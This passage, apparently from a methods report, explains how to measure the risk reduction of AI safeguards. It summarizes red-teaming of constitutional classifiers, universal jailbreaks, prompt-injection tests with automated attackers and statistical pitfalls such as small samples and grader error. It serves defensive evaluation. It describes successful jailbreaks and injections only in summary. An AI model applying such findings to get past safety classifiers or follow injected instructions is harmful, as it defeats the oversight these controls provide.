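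Very large budgets also hide differences between conditions. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of success per attempt without a control and 1% with it, and attempts are independent.

| Attempts | At least one success, off | At least one success, on | Absolute reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 4 points |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 31 points |
| 50 | 92% | 39% | 53 points |
| 500 | 100% | 99% | 1 point |

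An evaluator who allows 500 attempts would conclude that the control does almost nothing, while one who allows 50 would conclude that it lowers the attacker's chance of success by 53 percentage points. With the control in place, the attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance of success instead of 14, about five times as many. That increase hardly matters to an attacker who can automate attempts for a fraction of a cent each, but it matters a lot if every blocked attempt risks an account ban.

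Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense shouldn't count as secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of ordinary hardware can defeat it in a day. This is a good reason not to call the defense a barrier. A company that wants to know how much risk a control removes should still measure how much computing time it takes to defeat, because many attackers don't have a cluster.

Some controls lose little effectiveness when the attacker adapts. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reports that a defense against prompt injection held in 94% of cases in a fixed test and 87% when another model adapted the attacks. The 87% figure comes from only 30 scenarios with a budget of 10, and its uncertainty interval runs from 70% to 95%. A stronger attacker might also have succeeded more often.

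### Measuring the effort: Constitutional Classifiers

If attackers can eventually beat a control, it makes sense to measure evasion effort, which is the time, money or number of attempts they need. Some of the best evidence comes from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained two classifiers to stop a chatbot from helping people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and used language models to generate training examples from it. One classifier reads the user's input, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

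The main concern was the universal jailbreak, one strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. A novice who needs help with every step of a long process gains less from a single leaked answer than from a universal jailbreak.

The paper describes two different systems, and readers can easily combine their results by mistake:

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
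| Attacks | Human red-teamers, about 4,720 hours | 5,681 prepared jailbreak attempts |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Success fell from 86% to under 5% |
| Effect on ordinary use | Refused about 44% of traffic | Refused 0.38 percentage points more traffic |

The later version also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The red-teamers never attacked this version, so the paper doesn't show that a system with so few false blocks can withstand thousands of hours of attacks by people.

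The fall from 86% to under 5% comes from a direct comparison with the classifiers off and on, so they removed at least 81 percentage points. But the attacks were a fixed set, and nobody revised the ones this system blocked. The test was still harder than most of its kind, because the researchers kept some attack types out of the classifiers' training data and included some attempts designed to beat systems with classifiers.

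Attackers in the human test could adapt to the control. Anthropic invited 405 people, an estimated 183 of whom were active. It described the system's architecture to them and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that answered ten target questions. It paid out $95,000. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of a model without safeguards. When the researchers required detail similar to that model's, no participant answered more than six questions, even across all their reports.

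The 4,720 hours are the total for all active participants, an average of about 26 hours each, not the time it takes to beat the prototype. The test is therefore weak evidence about someone who works on the problem for several hundred hours. The estimate has a wide 90% interval, from 3,242 to 7,417 hours, and relies partly on participants' self-reports, which may make it too high.

Sharma and colleagues had no comparison group attacking the same model without classifiers. They note that some established universal jailbreaks still work on models without classifiers, so jailbreaking the unprotected model would probably have taken little effort. The classifiers therefore plausibly added a great deal of work. To measure how much, an evaluator would have to give a second group the same questions and prizes but an unprotected model, then compare how long each group took.

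The researchers did run one comparison of components using prompts from the red-teaming:

| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

A rate of 16% is very low for a model with no safety training. Sharma and colleagues think the red-teamers had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the classifiers, so even a fully compliant model often didn't give the harmful answer. As in the third row of the email table, the attacks were tuned to the protected system and then reused on the unprotected one. On these prompts, both classifiers together lowered the safety-trained model's rate by 13.5 percentage points, compared with at least 81 on the prepared set. The relative reductions are much closer, at 96%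 and at least 94%, though the two tests used different classifiers and grading rules.

The grader may also have made the prototype look worse than it was. The highest-scoring reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the automatic scoring, so the researchers believe many of those answers were much less helpful than their scores would suggest. In another apparent success, the classifier worked and flagged the answer, but the control as a whole failed because a deployment error let the model continue briefly.

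### The successor system

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first looked for weaknesses in the earlier design and found two classes of attack that could get past it. The earlier output classifier evaluated answers without the questions, while the new "exchange classifier" evaluates both together. Because this takes more compute, the researchers then built a two-stage version in which a lighter classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe that uses the protected model's internal activity and adds almost no compute.

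Red-teamers received eight questions. A single attack counted as a serious break if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave. The table converts the break rates into attempts per break.

| System | Serious breaks | Attempts per break | Classifier cost relative to the earlier design | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
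| Earlier design | 13 | 53,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 113,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 114,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

By this measure, red-teamers needed nearly four times as many attempts to break the final version as to break the earlier design. The final version's classifiers also cost about a thirtieth as much to run. If the earlier design added about 24% to the cost of running the model, as in the 2025 paper, the final version adds less than 1%.

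The paper also compares the final version's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper. Most of that drop can't come from the new architecture, because the earlier design had a refusal rate of only 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it with current settings. The 0.05% includes justified refusals, so the rate of false blocks may be even lower.

The evidence on robustness is weaker than the evidence on cost. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts on the final version over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious break. At the earlier design's rate, they would have found about 3.7 in that many attempts, so the difference could be partly luck. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the questions and prizes changed during the program. Attempts per break can rise without any gain in robustness if attackers start using scripts, which make many more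 attempts per hour than a person.

The hours attackers spent give a more mixed picture. Red-teamers found four universal jailbreaks for the earlier design, after an average of 27 self-reported hours, and one for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. The one serious break of the final version took 30 hours, though it wasn't universal. In the bounty program, no jailbreak of the two-stage version produced answers to every question with detail similar to an unprotected model's. But experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. A figure for evasion effort therefore applies to a particular group of attackers, and a report should describe their skills and tools along with their hours.

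None of the four groups attacked a model without classifiers, so the study can't show the total effect of having them. It estimates the effect of replacing one generation of classifiers with the next, which is what a company already using the older generation needs to know.

Getting past the classifiers can also cost the attacker something other than time. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, while applying two attacks that work against the earlier design. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. Guessing among four answers would score 25%, so the first attack left the model little better than chance on these questions. An evaluator who counts both attacks as equal successes would miss that difference. The researchers still worry about such attacks because the damage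 varies so much, which suggests that attackers could find others that leave more of the model's ability intact. (How added effort and worse answers translate into less harm is a separate problem.)

### How the number of attempts changes the result

Most developers don't publish hours of effort, but some report attack success after one attempt and after many. Anthropic did this in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, using an automated attacker called Shade, from the company Gray Swan. In one test, the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, and the attacker had 200 attempts to refine an injection for each goal. With extended thinking, the results were:

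| Attempts | Without safeguards | With safeguards | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.8% | 9.7% | 8.1 points | 46% |
| 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 points | 27% |

The safeguards remove more percentage points at 200 attempts but a smaller share of the successes.

The second row can't be calculated from the first. If every attempt had a 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would get through 98% of the time within 20 attempts, and almost always within 200. In the test, about a fifth of the scenarios withstood all 200 attempts even without safeguards. The 17.8% is an average across scenarios, some easy to attack and others very hard, so an evaluator who wants to know how often attacks succeed within 200 attempts has to run all 200.

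The 200-attempt percentages match 11 and 8 successes in 14 scenarios, the number Anthropic gives for a later version of the test. If this version also used 14, the 21.5-point reduction is a difference of three scenarios. The result is reasonable evidence that the safeguards don't stop a persistent attacker, but not a precise measure of how much they help.

These results depended heavily on the attacker's strength. An older version of Shade never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, so it was no longer informative, and Anthropic and Gray Swan built a stronger one. Against Opus 4.6 without safeguards or extended thinking, the old attacker succeeded on 0.29% of single attempts and the new one on 20.0%. At 200 attempts, the rates were 7.14% and 85.7%. With the old attacker, even a perfect safeguard could have lowered the 200-attempt rate by only 7.14 percentage points.

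In the coding test, attacks on Opus 4.6 never succeeded with or without the safeguards, so there was no measured risk for the safeguards to reduce. On the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, the safeguards cut the attack success rate from 18.3% to 1.6% at one attempt and from 70.0% to 25.0% at 200. These reductions show that the safeguards can work, but a company that runs only the newer model shouldn't use them as estimates for its own system.

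A browser test in the same system card shows why a control that removes slightly less risk can be the better choice. Attacks on Opus 4.6 with standard thinking succeeded on 0.49% of attempts without safeguards, 0.03% with the old safeguards and 0.08% with the new ones. But Anthropic reports that the new safeguards produced 15 times fewer false positives in production traffic.

### Results for newer models

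In the system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, Anthropic reports success both by attempt and by scenario. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario in the coding and computer-use tests and 10 in the browser test. The safeguard was a set of probes in the first two tests. In the browser test it was "auto mode", which combines probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. These results are with thinking on:

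| Test | Model | Successful attempts, off → on | Scenarios broken, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.56% → 0.18% | 13 → 4 of 40 |
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% → 2.09% | 23 → 15 of 40 |
| Coding | Mythos 5 | 0.45% → 0.41% | 8 → 11 of 40 |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.54% → 0.25% | 1 → 1 of 14 |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% → 5.11% | 7 → 8 of 14 |
| Browser | Opus 5 | 3.70% → 0% | 11 → 0 of 129 |
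| Browser | Mythos 5 | 29.7% → 0% | 71 → 0 of 129 |

In two rows, the probes reduced the share of successful attempts, but the attacker broke more scenarios. For Mythos 5 in the coding test, the attacker succeeded about 33 times instead of 36, but in 11 scenarios instead of eight. Chance could easily produce such a change, and there is no good reason to think the probes made those scenarios more vulnerable. But because the two measures can move in opposite directions, an evaluator should choose the main one before seeing the results.

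The coding test is only partly adaptive. Anthropic tuned the attacker on an earlier set of models and used it on the new ones, so a low success rate for Opus 5 may partly reflect attacks that don't transfer well. In the computer-use test, Anthropic optimized the attacker directly against the test cases.

The browser test used attacks from professional red-teamers, in environments Anthropic selected so that the model always saw the attacks. But the system card doesn't describe a separate search for attacks that get past auto mode, so the zeros are better evidence about good existing attacks than about an attacker who has studied auto mode. The test also measured the probes and the classifier only together, so it can't show whether an attack has to defeat both independently, as Anthropic states.

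All these tests are harsher than reality in one respect. Anthropic points out that its attackers optimize against the exact scenarios in the test, while a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's setup and risks detection with every attempt. The results are therefore more useful for comparing conditions than for predicting how often real attacks will succeed.

### Fable and Mythos as a natural pair

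When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it described them as the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos for a small group of approved users. It kept this arrangement for versions 5.1 and 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and organizations with a legitimate need can apply for Mythos.

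The two versions are close to an ideal pair for measuring those safeguards because they have the same training and ability. An evaluator could give both the same harmful requests, let separate attackers with equal budgets optimize against each, and attribute the difference in results to the safeguards.

The off condition still includes some safeguards. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" in these areas, so comparing the two versions measures what the stricter safeguards add to the permissive ones. People with access to Mythos have also already passed a check, so comparing misuse rates in real traffic would mix the effect of the safeguards with the effect of vetting.

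Comparing Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1 can also show how much the safeguards reduce performance on harmless tasks. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, reports that Anthropic's own results put Fable about five points below Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and that the company attributes the gap to its cybersecurity safeguards. According to paddo, the tasks don't involve cybersecurity, so most of the lost points would be false blocks.

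Comparing Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.8 would not isolate the effect of Fable's safeguards, because the underlying models also differ. In the Opus 5 system card's tests without added safeguards, coding attacks succeeded on 7.03% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.45% against Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5. Browser attacks succeeded at similar rates, 31.5% and 29.7%. An evaluator who compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 could therefore credit Fable's safeguards with a large reduction in coding attacks and almost none in browser attacks, when the models already differed in that way without them.

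Even the comparison between Fable and Mythos is complicated, because Fable 5's safeguards send flagged requests to Opus 4.8. Suppose they send it a random 20% of coding requests. At the rates above, injections would succeed on 0.8 × 0.45% + 0.2 × 7.03% = 1.8% of attempts, about four times the rate for Mythos 5 alone. A safeguard against misuse by users would then make those users more vulnerable to attacks by others. Anthropic found a related effect with Opus 5, which scored slightly worse on some measures of alignment when flagged requests went to Opus 4.8. The company still judged the combined system safer, because Opus 4.8 is less capable of doing harm. To separate these effects, an evaluator has to record which model answered each request and count misuse and prompt injection separately.

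## Comparing failure rates from small samples

When Anthropic tested coding attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, none succeeded, with or without the safeguards. A test with no failures suggests that the failure rate is low, but the number of runs limits how low a rate we can infer.

Suppose the email agent gets through 300 independent attacked tasks without a harmful action. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. At a rate of 1% that is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, and at any higher rate it is smaller still. The evaluator can therefore rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. Setting the chance to exactly 5% gives the bound for any number of runs n:

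(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the exact version and uses it to plan trials. For example, an evaluator who wants to show that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000 runs without a failure.

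Zero failures in both conditions provide almost no evidence about whether the control works. With 300 runs each, both failure rates could be anywhere from 0 to about 1%, so the control might reduce risk by up to one percentage point, do nothing, or increase it by up to one point. The risk ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. If the agent fails once in 1,000 runs without the control, both conditions would have zero failures 74% of the time with a perfect control and 55% of the time with a useless one.

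### Intervals for small counts

For counts above zero, evaluators usually report a 95% interval. The method should produce intervals that contain the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. The textbook formula, for a measured rate p̂ from n runs, is:

p̂ ± 1.96 √[p̂(1 − p̂) / n]

This method assumes that the errors are normally distributed, but they aren't when failures are rare, because the count can't go below zero. With no failures, the square root is zero and the interval has no width, as if the evaluator were certain.

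The Clopper-Pearson or "exact" interval uses the binomial distribution instead of the normal approximation. Its upper end is the failure rate at which the test would produce the observed number of failures or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Its lower end is the rate at which the test would produce the observed number or more only 2.5% of the time. The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but calculates the spread from each candidate rate rather than from the measured one, so it doesn't shrink to zero width when the test finds no failures.

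| Failures | Normal | Exact | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 300 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.22% | 0% to 1.26% |
| 2 of 300 | −0.25% to 1.59% | 0.08% to 2.39% | 0.18% to 2.40% |
| 20 of 1,000 | 1.13% to 2.87% | 1.23% to 3.07% | 1.30% to 3.07% |

The exact bound for 0 of 300 is higher than the rule of three's 1% because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for error at each end. The last row shows the email agent from the first section, which passed its test because the company's limit was 3%. The normal interval ends below that limit, but the other two end just above it.

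*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tests these methods on simulated evaluations with known true rates. With 100 questions, the normal formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over true rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and the problem is much worse for rare failures. At a true rate of 1%, a test of 100 runs contains no failures 37% of the time, and the normal interval then always misses the true rate. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson or Bayesian intervals to exact ones, which tend to be wider than necessary. For a claim that a system is safe, however, an interval that is slightly too wide is better than one that is too narrow.

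Comparing failure rates between two conditions requires a confidence interval for the difference. *PresenceBench* (2026), which tests how language models adapt to a user's state, recorded six safety failures in 72 cases with an added response policy and one in 72 without it. The difference is 6.9 percentage points, but an interval built from the two Wilson intervals runs from −0.6 to 15.7 points. Because that interval includes zero, the sixfold difference in failures could be due to chance.

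### Counting discordant pairs

If both conditions ran the same tasks, the evaluator can use the exact McNemar test. It uses only the discordant pairs. If the control has no effect, each discordant pair is like a coin toss, equally likely to favor either condition. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the off run failed, and c the number in which only the on run failed. The two-sided p-value, the probability of a split at least this uneven if the control does nothing, is:

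p = 2 × Σ C(b + c, i) / 2^(b + c), summed from i = 0 to the smaller of b and c

Here C(b + c, i) is the number of ways to choose i pairs out of b + c. When b equals c, p is 1. If six pairs all favor the control, p is 2/64, or 0.031, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. With five pairs, p is 2/32, or 0.063, which is above the threshold.

| Pairs favoring the control | Pairs against it | Exact p | Mid-p |
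|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.070 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.070 | 0.039 |

A single failure that occurs only with the control on is enough to undo the result from six favorable pairs.

The last column shows the mid-p version of the test, which is less strict because it subtracts the probability of the exact split observed from the exact test's p-value. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend it because the exact test is too cautious. At a 5% threshold, the exact test gave false positives barely more than 3% of the time, even with 100 pairs. The mid-p version's false positive rate never exceeded 5% in any of the 9,595 scenarios they calculated. Either version is defensible, but the evaluator has to choose before seeing the data, because with five favorable pairs the result is significant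 under one version and not the other.

If the off condition fails once in 1,000 runs and the control stops every failure, it takes about 6,000 paired runs, or 12,000 runs in total, to expect six discordant pairs. Because the number of failures varies by chance, 6,000 pairs give only a 55% chance of seeing at least six. An 80% chance takes about 7,900 pairs.

An imperfect control needs far more. If it halves the failure rate, and failures strike at random rather than on particular tasks, 1,000 pairs will on average include one that favors the control and half a pair that counts against it. The evaluator would then need about 45,000 pairs for an 80% chance of a significant result. (Direct sampling becomes impractical for failures much rarer than this.)

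### Repeats and near-copies

All these calculations assume independent runs. Testers often break that assumption by running each prompt many times or by writing variants of a few attacks.

If the 300 clean runs consist of 30 prompts repeated ten times each, the 1% bound may be far too low. In the extreme case, where a prompt either always causes a failure or never does, the nine repeats of each prompt add no information. The evaluator then has 30 independent results, and the upper bound is 9.5%.

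Most cases lie between these extremes. Survey statisticians describe them with the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an estimate:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs in each group and ρ is the correlation between results from the same group. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested the formula on math problems generated from templates. When the 100 problems in a test came from 100 different templates, the score typically varied by 2.7 percentage points from one selection to another. With ten variants of each of ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points. The correlation was about 0.74, so the design effect was 1 + 9 × 0.74, or about 7.7, and the 100 problems gave about as much information as 13 independent ones.

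Grouping matters less when a group's members have little in common. In a coding benchmark, Qiu found a typical correlation of only 0.034 between tasks from the same software project. Forty tasks from two projects still gave about as much information as 26 random ones.

An evaluator can allow for groups by resampling them whole:

1. Put all runs that share a source, such as a template or an attack scenario, into one group.
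2. Draw groups at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test. Keep every run in each group, from both conditions.
3. Calculate the difference between the two failure rates.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

*AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of unsafe actions by workplace agents, estimated the uncertainty in its failure rates by resampling source tasks instead of individual cases. Its 328 cases came from 76 source tasks, so it drew 76 tasks with replacement and repeated this 5,000 times. The near-copies in *Deletion Is Not Substitution* should be grouped and resampled in the same way.

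Resampling doesn't work with very few groups. In Qiu's tests, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two software projects and never with one. Resampling also doesn't work when the sample contains no failures, because every resample then contains none either. Qiu instead estimates the correlation from earlier results and widens the interval accordingly. For a safety control, those results could come from an older model that failed more often.

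The McNemar test has the same weakness. Six discordant pairs from six versions of one malicious email may be the same discovery counted six times. A simple and cautious remedy is to give each group one vote, for the condition with fewer failures, and apply the coin-toss calculation to the votes.

Repeating a prompt is still useful for finding out how the system handles it. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran safety prompts 20 times each on the open model Llama 3.1 8B. A single run matched the majority result 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three runs matched it 95% of the time. But an evaluator with a fixed budget who wants the failure rate over many kinds of attack will usually learn more from trying a new attack than from repeating an old one.

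### Letting the prior decide

A Bayesian estimate combines the test results with a prior, which expresses what the evaluator believed about the failure rate beforehand. The usual prior for a rate is a beta distribution with two parameters, a and b. It works roughly like having already seen a failures in a + b runs. After r failures in n new runs, the average estimate is:

(a + r) / (a + b + n)

The prior can determine the answer when there are no failures, but it hardly matters when there are many. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) explains this with a medical example. An old contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 people. A new one has caused none in its first 167 patients.

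| Prior | a, b | 95% upper bound on the reaction rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every rate equally likely | 1, 1 | 1.8% |
| Jeffreys prior, another standard "neutral" choice | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.1% |
| New agent probably resembles the old one | 0.042, 27.96 | 0.11% |

The highest bound is 16 times the lowest, although the data are the same. Even the two supposedly neutral priors disagree.

The prior can also determine the result when an evaluator compares two conditions. The email agent had no failures in 300 runs with the filter and none in 300 without it. An evaluator who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely gets an average estimate of 1/302 for both conditions, so the estimated reduction is zero. A colleague thinks the rate is about 1% without the filter and 0.1% with it, and gives each belief the weight of 1,000 earlier runs. The colleague's estimates are 10/1,300 without the filter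 and 1/1,300 with it, a reduction of 0.69 percentage points. That reduction comes entirely from the colleague's prior, because the test results were the same in both conditions.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the uniform prior, which treats every rate as equally likely, so that the benchmark results alone determine the error bars. Winkler and colleagues object that this prior puts half its weight on rates above 50%, which nobody believes about a rare event. Each position is reasonable for a different purpose. A company deciding whether to keep a filter should use what it knows from earlier models, but a published claim that the filter works shouldn't depend on how confident the company already was. Reporting the estimate under both a uniform prior and one based on earlier models shows readers how much the test itself contributed.

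Winkler and colleagues also warn that a cautious estimate of the failure rate can exaggerate a control's benefit when used in a later calculation. If the company uses the 1% upper bound as its failure rate without the filter and assumes a rate of zero with the filter, it credits the filter with a reduction of one percentage point that nobody has measured.

### Stopping when the result looks good

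Ordinary p-values aren't valid if an evaluator checks the results as they come in and stops once the control looks effective, because each check is another opportunity for chance to make an ineffective control look effective. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), a study of survey methods, simulated 1,000 surveys in which the factor of interest had no effect and calculated a p-value after every ten respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th. The p-value fell to 0.05 or below at some point in about 35% of the surveys, instead of the nominal 5%.

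The simplest protection is to fix the number of runs in advance. Evaluators who want the option to stop early can use "anytime-valid" intervals, which, as *CELEUS* (2026) explains, remain valid whenever they stop. These intervals are wider than ordinary ones for the same number of runs.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a Bayesian alternative from the UK AI Security Institute. The software stops testing when an estimate is precise enough, whether or not the result is favorable, and can also stop when further runs no longer add much precision. In nine trial settings, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% and changed the scores very little.

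When failures are rare, a long series of zeros produces a narrow interval, even though the first failure may simply not have occurred yet. If the estimated rate is below 1%, Pilditch's software therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before deciding whether to stop. He checked this safeguard separately, but none of the nine settings had a rate that low, so the savings are weak evidence about tests of rare failures.

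Pilditch notes that Bayesian conclusions are valid in principle under any stopping rule. This holds only to the extent that the prior and the statistical model are right. In one of his simulations, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time contained it about 80% of the time.

### When the grader is wrong

Even thousands of independent runs give a misleading answer if the grader's errors outnumber the failures. For example, a control might cut the true failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, a 90% reduction. The grader catches every real failure but also wrongly flags 1 in 200 safe runs.

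| Per 100,000 runs | Control off | Control on |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 100 | 10 |
| Safe runs wrongly flagged | 500 | 500 |
| All flagged runs | 600 | 510 |

The measured reduction is 90 out of 600, or 15%. The grader is right about 99.5% of runs, which most researchers would consider excellent. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) gives a medical example of the problem. If a disorder affects one newborn in 250,000 and a test wrongly flags one healthy baby in 13,000, about 95% of the babies it flags will be healthy.

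The false flags cancel out in the absolute reduction, but they add noise. An unpaired comparison would need roughly 108,000 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, compared with about 11,000 if the grader were perfect.

A standard formula, the Rogan-Gladen correction, recovers the true rate:

true rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (detection rate − false-flag rate)

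The detection rate is the share of real failures that the grader flags. In the off condition, the unrounded share flagged is 0.5995%, so the true failure rate is (0.5995% − 0.5%) / (100% − 0.5%), or 0.1%.

To use the formula, the evaluator has to estimate the grader's error rates by having people check a sample of its decisions. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for including the uncertainty from that sample in the final interval. In one of its examples, about 200 human-checked answers give an interval less than 10 percentage points wide. That precision is useful for comparing chatbots, but not for measuring a failure rate of 0.1%. If the evaluator above estimated the false-flag rate at 0.6% instead of 0.5%, the corrected failure rate in the off condition would fall just below zero. Measuring the false-flag rate to within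 0.05 percentage points would take about 76,000 human-checked safe runs.

The correction also produces impossible rates in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of made-up product recommendations, applied it to four results from a movie catalog. One of the error rates was based on three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

For rare failures, having people check every flagged run is often less work. The example has 1,110 flagged runs, and checking them would recover the true counts of 100 and 10. This doesn't find failures that the grader missed, so people also need to check some unflagged runs. Even finding no failures in 3,000 unflagged runs would only show that the grader missed failures in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 of them, and that limit is as high as the failure rate the evaluator is trying to measure. The checkers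 shouldn't see the grader's verdict before giving their own. The recommendation study's labeling form displayed the grader's verdict, and the researchers acknowledge that this pulls people's answers toward it.

Many researchers skip the correction when a grader agrees well with people. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that significance tests on uncorrected scores produce too many false discoveries. With numerical scores, the risk of false discoveries was often highest when agreement was "almost perfect". His free software corrects the scores with a human-labeled sample and does not report statistics if there are fewer than 15 labels.

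The grader's error rates can also differ with the control on and off. A control may make the agent's answers shorter, or add warnings that the grader misreads. If the grader wrongly flagged 1 in 200 safe runs with the control off and 1 in 150 with it on, the measured failure rate would rise from 0.60% to 0.68%, and a control that stops 90% of failures would appear to increase them.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) studied how a grader's errors affect comparisons of two models. He measured the grader's quality by its detection rate minus its false-flag rate, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. Applying the grader's error rates on one model to both could produce a confident estimate of their difference with the wrong sign. An evaluator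 testing a control should therefore have people check the grader separately in each condition.

### When the grader resembles the control

Measurements overstate a control's benefit most when the grader and the control miss the same harmful answers, a problem that Rando and colleagues raised about output filters. Suppose the grader recognizes 80 of 100 harmful answers, and an output filter blocks the same 80. The true number of harmful answers falls from 100 to 20, but the measured number falls from 80 to 0.

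| | Grader's count, off | Grader's count, on | Measured reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and grader miss different answers at random | 80 | 16 | 80% |
| Filter and grader miss the same answers | 80 | 0 | 100% |

In the second row, the 20 answers that get past the filter are exactly those the grader can't recognize, so its detection rate with the filter on is zero. The evaluator would report a perfect control. Correcting for the 80% detection rate wouldn't help, because zero divided by 0.8 is still zero. The evaluator could discover the error only by checking unflagged answers from the condition with the filter on.

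Complete overlap is extreme, but partial overlap is likely if the filter and the grader use the same model or similar instructions, or if the developer tuned the filter on the grader's labels. Where possible, the evaluator should grade by the concrete result, such as whether the email agent forwarded a private message. Otherwise, a grader from a different model family is better than one related to the filter, though different models can still make the same mistakes.

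The choice of scorer can matter more than the choice of test prompts. A scorer includes the grading model, its instructions and the threshold for calling an answer unsafe. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested 13 open models with every combination of harmful prompts and scorers from five safety benchmarks. Changing the scorer typically moved a model's unsafe rate by 15.5 percentage points, and changing the prompts moved it by 9.9. The scorer had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models, so the researchers call the comparison suggestive. Some individual differences were much larger. With one benchmark's prompts, the unsafe rate was 97% using that benchmark's own scorer and about 12% using another's.

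Khan and Hadfield-Menell generated each answer once and gave it to all five scorers. They compared models rather than controls, so their results don't show how much a change of scorer would alter a measured risk reduction. An evaluator can find out with little extra work by giving saved runs from the on and off conditions to several scorers. If one scorer finds that a filter stops 80% of failures and another finds 30%, people should read the answers on which the two disagree before anyone reports a figure.

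## Estimating failures too rare to observe

If an agent fails once in a million tasks and a control halves that rate, an evaluator would need about 45 million paired runs for an 80% chance of a significant result. Failures this rare still matter at scale. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that failures nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent in deployment. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure that occurs once in a million messages would occur about 2,500 times a day.

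Evaluators can estimate the rate of failures too rare to observe in four ways. They can test only tasks that contain a hazard, make failures artificially common and correct the estimate for this, split a rare failure into more likely steps, or extrapolate from the most dangerous inputs in a small test. Each method estimates one failure rate at a time, and an estimate that is accurate enough on its own may be far too rough for comparing two rates.

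### Testing only tasks with the hazard

Many failures can happen only when a task contains a hazard, such as a planted instruction in an email. In that case:

failure rate = share of tasks with the hazard × failure rate given the hazard

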